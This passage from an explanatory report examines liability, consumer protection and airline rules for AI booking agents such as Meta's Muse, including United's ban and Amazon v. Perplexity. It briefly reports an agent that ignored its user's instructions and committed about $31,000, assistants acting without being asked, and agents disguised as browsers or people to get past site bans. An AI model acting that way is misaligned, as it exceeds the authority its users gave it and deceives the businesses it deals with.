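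These two statements are compatible because reasonable skill and care is a standard for how a company works and doesn't guarantee the result. A traveller in London whose agent booked a nonrefundable room by mistake would have to show that Meta had been careless. It would help to prove that the software never compared the room's refund terms with the traveller's request before paying. The claim would be much weaker if Meta had built and tested such a check and it failed once.

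The new wording may also add less than it seems to. UK law already makes reasonable skill and care part of a company's contract with a consumer, according to El Balad's *بوليتيكو*, an Arabic account of a comparison by the news outlet Politico. No court has yet applied that standard to harm caused by an AI agent.

The FCA, the UK's financial regulator, published a statement on 24 November, the day Muse launched in the UK. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, a company can't avoid regulation by calling itself a technology provider if its agent does something that requires authorisation, such as providing payment services. The FCA also wants regulated firms to consider whether to accept payments that an AI agent instructs, and what liabilities they would take on. Cyprus Mail reports that the FCA advised consumers to make sure they understand what protections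 they have, "if any".

Regulators have little evidence so far on how Muse handles British users' money. Media Drum World reports that the FCA suggested testing the agent in its sandbox and that Meta declined. Colin Payne, the FCA's head of innovation, said such tests normally take weeks or months to plan and that Meta had told the regulator about the launch only a month before. Meta said it had "engaged constructively" with the relevant regulators.

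In a joint letter to ministers on 16 November, the CMA, the FCA and two other regulators asked providers to reassess their agents whenever the product changes. Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) gives the example of an update that removes a confirmation step. After such an update, an agent that used to ask a traveller before every purchase could buy without asking, even though its name and app stayed the same.

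Plans for new rules are at an early stage. The FCA said in October that it would work with industry, other regulators and AI developers on a framework for agents in finance, covering delegated authority and accountability, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The Treasury published an AI plan for financial services in July. According to GoCardless' *AI Adoption Plan* (2026), the Treasury's plan recommends that the FCA review how general-purpose AI tools give financial guidance outside regulation, where users often don't realise that the usual complaints routes don't apply. Clearer labels would tell travellers whether those routes exist, but wouldn't settle who pays when an agent books a hotel in the wrong city.

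El Balad reports that the Law Commission has proposed counting software, including AI, as a product, which could make companies liable for some kinds of harm without proof of carelessness. But product liability in the UK currently covers injury and damage to property, so it doesn't cover a wasted hotel payment.

### What the terms promise

Meta accepts more responsibility for Muse in the UK than in the United States. The table compares Meta's terms for the two countries, as El Balad describes them, with Delta's (2025) terms for its own AI assistants.

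| | Muse in the US | Muse in the UK | Delta's AI tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes | Meta excludes liability for mistaken, unintended or unauthorised actions, as far as the law allows | Meta must use reasonable skill and care | Delta disclaims responsibility for inaccurate answers, and the user must check them |
| Most the company will pay | $250, except for gross negligence, wilful misconduct or fraud | No cap | No fixed amount, but Delta limits its liability as far as the law allows |
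| Costs that follow from the mistake | Within the $250 | No cap, if the user can prove carelessness | Excluded, even if Delta was negligent |

Under the American terms, the $250 cap applies only to claims that the exclusion of liability doesn't already bar. If the law allows Meta to exclude liability for an ordinary mistake, the traveller gets nothing for the Florida room.

The exclusion also covers actions the user never authorised. In The Paypers' *Meta brings Muse AI agent to the UK with retail partners* (2026), Meta says Muse cannot make a purchase without the user's approval. If that safeguard failed, an American user who had relied on the assurance could lose money, and the terms would make the user bear the loss. A court might give some weight to the assurance, for the same reason that it might look past a label such as "just a tool".

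Delta's terms conflict with the reasoning in *Moffatt*. Rivers held that customers don't have to check a chatbot's answer against the rest of an airline's website, whereas Delta makes checking the user's "sole responsibility". Delta could rely on that wording in a way Air Canada failed to, but a customer might reply that an airline's assistant is pointless if they have to look up every answer again.

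Delta's terms also fit wrong answers better than wrong actions. They took effect in April 2025, before its assistant could cancel flights, and they make users responsible for what they do after reading an answer. A customer can check a statement about baggage before packing, but has no such chance before the assistant cancels a flight by mistake. Delta's general limit on liability would still apply, unless Delta has since changed it or the customer's local law overrides it.

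A company's terms of service cannot override consumer protection law. Morgan Lewis cites the US Federal Trade Commission's 2024 statement that there is "no AI exemption from the laws on the books". If an agent misstates a room's location or refund terms, the company may have misled the customer even though no employee wrote the message. State attorneys general can also investigate if many customers suffer the same kind of mistake. However, an investigation can take years, and a single traveller's complaint about a wrong room is unlikely to prompt one.

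The agent provider may have its own reasons for a low cap. Many agents run on another company's language model, and Stern and Greenwood found that many model companies put a great deal of liability on the businesses that build on their models. A small provider might therefore have to pay for a misread "Naples" even if the model caused the error. Morgan Lewis recommends that the companies involved agree in their contracts who pays for such errors, because otherwise the hotel can blame the booking platform, the platform the AI company, and the AI company the traveller's wording.

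### Why $640 may not be enough

Even if the agent provider agrees to refund the Florida room in full, the traveller who landed in Italy on 12 May still needs a room that night.

Morgan Lewis says the costs of a booking error can include the difference in room rates, replacement lodging, ground transport, cancellation and change fees, and reasonable incidental expenses. It also warns that a last-minute room could cost three times as much as the original, which would be $1,920 for the Naples trip.

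The traveller always expected to spend $640 on a hotel. With the wrong booking, the traveller pays that amount for a useless room and then pays for the replacement as well, plus perhaps $40 for a taxi because the only free room is outside the centre. The extra cost is therefore the full price of the new room and the taxi. How much of it the traveller bears depends on what the provider pays:

| What the provider pays | Traveller's loss if the new room costs $750 | Traveller's loss if it costs $1,920 |
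|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $790 | $1,960 |
| $250 | $540 | $1,710 |
| $640, the price of the wrong room | $150 | $1,320 |
| All reasonable costs | $0 | $0 |

A refund covers most of the loss when the replacement is cheap, but only about a third when the traveller has to take whatever is left. A credit towards a future trip would be worth even less to someone who no longer trusts the agent.

Delta excludes consequential and incidental losses. A company with a similar exclusion could argue that the price of the wrong room is a direct loss, but that the taxi and the higher room rate are consequences its terms exclude. A traveller who wants to know what an agent provider will pay should check how its terms treat replacement costs as well as the cap.

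Clear terms would define which errors qualify, how the company will verify them, how soon the traveller must report them and which costs it will repay. Morgan Lewis expects companies to refuse claims when the traveller gave wrong information, changed plans after booking, or approved an accurate confirmation without reading it. A confirmation that says only "Naples" for a flight to Italy doesn't clearly fit any of these cases, because the name could also mean the city in Florida.

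The traveller can reduce the dispute over costs by keeping receipts and taking a screenshot of the other rooms available that night. If the cheapest suitable room cost $750, the provider has good reason to reject a bill for $1,920. The agent could collect this evidence while it searches for a replacement, but it should leave the choice of room to the traveller, who may have to pay for it.

Compensation that arrives three weeks later doesn't help a traveller who has a problem at midnight. A liability cap limits what a company will pay, but it doesn't establish who has to help the user when a booking fails. Morgan Lewis suggests that the most important feature of an AI booking service may be the chance to reach a person before check-in closes.

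## Can an airline or hotel refuse the user's agent?

An agent needs permission from both the traveller and the airline to book a flight. The Chicago traveller can authorise it to spend $1,050, but the airline decides who may use its website and whose bookings it will accept. The agent also needs the airline's cooperation to look up or cancel a booking.

On 11 November 2026, United Airlines banned outside AI agents from booking its flights without its permission. Colhoun reports in *United Airlines Blocks Unauthorized Third-Party AI Bookings* that it was the first major US airline to do so.

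### United's rules

United changed both its website terms and its contract of carriage, the agreement that comes with every ticket. According to Search Engine Journal's *United Requires Permission For AI Agents, Keeps Search Indexing Open*, the website terms require United's written permission for any software that searches, books, buys or manages anything on its site or app with full or partial autonomy. This applies even if a person supervises the software and approves each action. Ordinary browsers, search engines and assistive technology are exempt.

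News reports disagree about whether AI agents may search United's site. *United Is Banning AI Agents From Booking Flights* (Small, 2026) reports that agents such as Muse can still browse the site to compare fares, but the terms Search Engine Journal describes forbid that too. Having the agent look for United's fares elsewhere is safer. United's FAQ allows AI search tools from Google Flights and Kayak as long as a person makes the booking, according to Islands' *One Popular US Airline Just Banned Third-Party AI Agents*.

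The ban in United's contract also covers assistants that reach its flights through a travel agency's interface, and agencies need United's permission to use their own AI tools. This affects Muse and Instinct, which often book flights through the intermediary Duffel, as Colhoun reports. When the ban began, United had not permitted any outside agent.

United's contract lists agents' bookings alongside hidden-city tickets, where a passenger buys a cheaper connecting trip and gets off at the connection. Rule 6.J.6 forbids using an agent to "make, modify or service a Ticket", and under Rule 5.H, United will cancel such bookings without notice. Bookings that agents made before 11 November are exempt. United's documents don't explain how it detects agents, so it is hard to predict how often it will cancel their bookings.

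If the Chicago traveller's agent buys a United flight on 1 March 2027, United could cancel the ticket at any time before departure. It is unclear whether the traveller would get the $1,050 back. Federal law requires a refund when an airline cancels a flight, but this flight would still operate. According to The Points Guy, United threatened to take customers' miles and ban them from flying for a different kind of improper reservation, made to profit from an expected delay. Those penalties predate the rule on agents and may not apply to it. A traveller who learns of the rule within 24 hours of a direct booking can still cancel for free and buy a seat themselves.

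### Do United's reasons justify the ban?

United is right that sharing a password with an agent is risky, because the agent could change the account or spend its miles. But United could ban password sharing without banning agents. American Airlines' terms (2025) let only the member, or a relative or colleague with the member's permission, log in with the member's password. The risk also doesn't explain why United bans purchases through a travel agency, where an AI agent may never need a United password.

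Agents sometimes make purchases their users did not intend. *United Airlines Moves To Ban Use Of AI Agents In Booking Flights* (Burg, 2026) describes a start-up founder, Sebastian Heyneman, who asked an agent to get him a speaking slot at the World Economic Forum in Davos. He said it ignored his instructions and agreed to a sponsorship costing about $31,000. Shem Malmquist, an aviation safety expert, told Burg that a passenger could plausibly deny what an agent had agreed to, leaving it unclear who was responsible.

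That is a good reason to require the passenger's approval, but United also bans purchases that the passenger has approved in every detail. American, by contrast, holds customers responsible for any AI tool they use. Airlines' own assistants can also do things customers didn't ask for, as Delta's did in the case that View from the Wing reported.

United's argument about safety declarations is strong for check-in but weak for booking. At check-in, passengers have to confirm that their bags contain no banned items, such as explosives, and an agent that hasn't seen the bags can't truthfully confirm this for them. But an agent could book the flight and leave check-in to the passenger. Travel Noire points out that United didn't say federal authorities had banned AI-assisted booking.

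The best explanation for such a broad ban is commercial. Engadget reports that United's chief executive, Scott Kirby, said he didn't want to create "another middleman". In CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, the aviation analyst Henry Harteveldt says that agents could be even more powerful intermediaries than Google, price-comparison sites and online travel agencies. According to Islands, JetBlue's president, Marty St. George, said that airlines are partly worried that AI companies could eventually want payment for bookings that now come directly. Avoiding that cost is a normal business motive, but it has little to do with protecting customers.

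Islands reports that critics also accuse United of a double standard because it uses AI for some of its own customer service despite customers' objections. The comparison isn't entirely fair, since United can test and correct its own software but not Meta's.

Automated searches also cost airlines money, according to Harteveldt, who says United doesn't want to pay for a surge of them but gives no amount. An agent that checked the Naples fare once a minute for two days would make 2,880 searches. At an assumed tenth of a cent each, they would cost the airline $2.88. That is little compared with a $1,050 sale, but a lot if most agents search without buying.

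Under its terms, American Airlines charges companies $500 for each unauthorised booking to cover lost revenue and administration. This isn't an estimate of what a search costs. United has reportedly detected few bookings by agents, but that doesn't show how often agents search. Even if agents' searches are expensive, an airline could limit their number without banning purchases.

### What other suppliers allow

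Other US airlines are more open to agents. This table is based on Travel Noire's account of their policies and Search Engine Journal's account of United's:

| Airline | What an outside agent may do | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| United | Nothing on its site or app | United can give written permission |
| Southwest | Search and compare flights in ChatGPT | The customer completes the purchase on Southwest's site |
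| Delta | Make certain bookings | The agent must authenticate itself, and the customer is responsible for authorising the purchase |
| American | Help buy tickets, for some tools | American monitors automated traffic and may block it |

Southwest's plugin, launched on 6 October, avoids much of what United objects to because the customer still pays on the airline's own site. For the same reason, the plugin can't buy a ticket unattended.

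Delta's position is less settled. In the Bloomberg interview quoted by Shaikh, its chief executive, Ed Bastian, said Delta can identify agents and will answer those looking for fares. He was more cautious about agents acting in a customer's account, because Delta knows who the customer is but not who the agent is.

American's written terms are stricter than its public position. They forbid customers from using an outside service provider that doesn't have American's written permission, and require them to manage bookings on American's site or app. They also ban virtual credit cards, which Muse uses at some US shops. The terms date from 2025 and American may have changed them, so an agent should check them before it pays.

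Companies outside the airline industry are also divided over AI agents. Amazon blocks Muse, Walmart has partnered with it, and Expedia and Booking work with OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *United Airlines moves to block AI agents from its platform*. A hotel could write terms like United's for its own website, but to keep agents out entirely, it would also need to control sales through any booking platform that accepts them.

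### Amazon v. Perplexity

The main US court case on whether a seller can keep agents out is about shopping. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser with an assistant that can place orders in a customer's Amazon account. Amazon accused Perplexity of secretly accessing customers' accounts and ignoring repeated requests to stop. Engadget's *Perplexity has successfully overturned Amazon's injunction on its AI shopping bot* reports that Amazon also alleges Perplexity disguised the agent as an ordinary Chrome browser. Perplexity replied that Amazon wanted to block agents because they don't look at its ads, according to The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity's AI shopping tools*.

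Amazon sued Perplexity under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. Under the federal law, Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without permission or beyond the permission it had, obtained information, and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. In March 2026 a district judge found strong evidence of a violation and temporarily barred Perplexity's assistant from Amazon.

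The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned that order on 4 August. Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, explains that the decision depended on how Comet works. The browser runs on the user's computer, where it requests and displays Amazon's pages. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly.

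The court concluded that the assistant is a tool, not a person, and that the user is the one accessing Amazon's computers. The Californian claim failed for the same reason. Amazon then asked the full court to reconsider, but on 10 September the court rejected its latest attempt to restore the ban, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The August ruling sent the case back to the district court, where Amazon can keep arguing its claims.

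The ruling may not protect every agent. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) notes that the court decided the question on the facts presented. Unlike Comet, Muse browses from a cloud computer that Meta provides. Meta's computer therefore requests the seller's pages, and a court could find that Meta is the one accessing the site.

The ruling also doesn't require any seller to accept an agent. Rijo notes that Amazon can still set rules through its terms of service. Search Engine Journal reports that Amazon blocked Meta's Muse in September under its conditions of use, which bind the shopper but not Meta. United's terms are meant to bind the traveller, the agent's operator and anyone the agent acts for. A traveller can therefore lose a booking even if the agent provider has broken no hacking law.

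### Should users have a right to delegate?

In *Delegation Rights* (July 2026), Zhang and Xu ask who should control whether an agent may use a customer's account. They define a delegation right as a user's right to let an automated agent do what the user is already allowed to do there, and nothing more. The user can withdraw permission at any time. The right wouldn't let an agent bypass security or send requests more often than the site allows.

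The argument for a right to use an agent is that the customer wants the same flight they could already book by typing and clicking themselves. Letting airlines block agents can also discourage useful services, through what economists call hold-up. Suppose an agent provider spends $1 million adapting its agent to an airline's website, which creates $1.5 million in value. The airline can then threaten to block the agent unless it gets half of that value. The provider would keep $750,000 and lose $250,000 overall, so it would not start the project, even though the service was worth more than it cost.

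The argument for the platform's control is that agents can harm everyone else by slowing down a website, making fraud harder to detect and exposing other people's data. If the agent provider bears only part of that harm, it has too little reason to prevent it.

Zhang and Xu favour giving agents a conditional right to use a platform. The platform could refuse an agent that didn't meet verifiable standards, such as proof of the user's authorisation, an audit record and a limit on requests, but it could not refuse one merely for being automated. In simulations, this worked better than giving either side full control. But the simulations used illustrative numbers, so the results don't show how much travellers or airlines would gain.

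The hold-up argument is also weaker for airlines than for a dominant shopping site, because the Chicago traveller can usually choose another airline. This limits what United can demand, though less so on a route where United has the only nonstop flight.

The two sides also disagree about what the customer is entitled to. United can argue that it has only offered its site to people, so customers have no right to use it through an agent. Zhang and Xu would reply that customers have a right to book, and that the ban restricts how they exercise that right. The Ninth Circuit's decision about who "accesses" a computer didn't settle this.

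### Fixing mistakes when the agent is shut out

United's ban also makes errors harder to correct. It covers changing and servicing tickets, so even a traveller who bought a flight without an agent can't use one to look up or cancel the booking on United's site.

If an airline blocks an agent just after the agent sends a payment, the outcome is as uncertain as after a timeout, and the traveller has to check with the airline. The agent can probably still look for a confirmation in the traveller's email, but the confirmation won't show whether the airline later cancelled the ticket.

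A cancellation by the airline can also make other bookings useless. Suppose United cancels the traveller's ticket on 11 May, the day after free cancellation ends at the Naples hotel. If the traveller can't find another flight, cancelling the room costs $160 (the price of one night) at the refundable rate, or the full $640 at the nonrefundable rate.

According to Yeni Şafak's *United Airlines restricts third-party AI agents over data risks*, United says its Digital Trust Center will tell customers where to get help if an agent does something unintended. But a customer who asks for help may have to reveal that an agent made the booking, which gives United grounds to cancel it. Customers would be more likely to report mistakes early if United promised not to penalise those who do.

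An agent could avoid the ban by pretending to be a person, but that would weaken the traveller's position in a dispute. The airline would have no reason to suspect that an agent had exceeded its authority, and it would be harder to tell an agent's mistake from a stolen card or a customer who had changed their mind. The agent provider's logs might then be the best evidence, even though the provider could be at fault.

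### Agents that identify themselves

An airline could instead accept agents that identify themselves, for example by signing their requests. It could let them search and book but leave the safety declaration to the passenger. It could also restrict one agent that searches too often without blocking the rest, and it would know which company to contact after a mistake.

Colhoun contrasts United's ban with the demonstration in which Booked AI's agent bought a flight the traveller had approved. That approach addresses much of United's concern about security and unintended purchases, but the agent is still an intermediary.

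Identifying agents is not yet routine. According to Search Engine Journal, for example, Muse doesn't publish a name that a website could use to give it separate instructions in robots.txt, the file that lists which pages bots may visit. Even after identifying an agent, an airline would need a signed mandate or other proof of the traveller's approval.

Agent providers also need a reason to identify their agents. If airlines block every agent that identifies itself, honest providers will lose customers to those that disguise theirs. Airlines could prevent this by publishing their conditions for agents and accepting any agent that meets them. United's terms let it approve agents at its discretion, so a provider can't count on approval.
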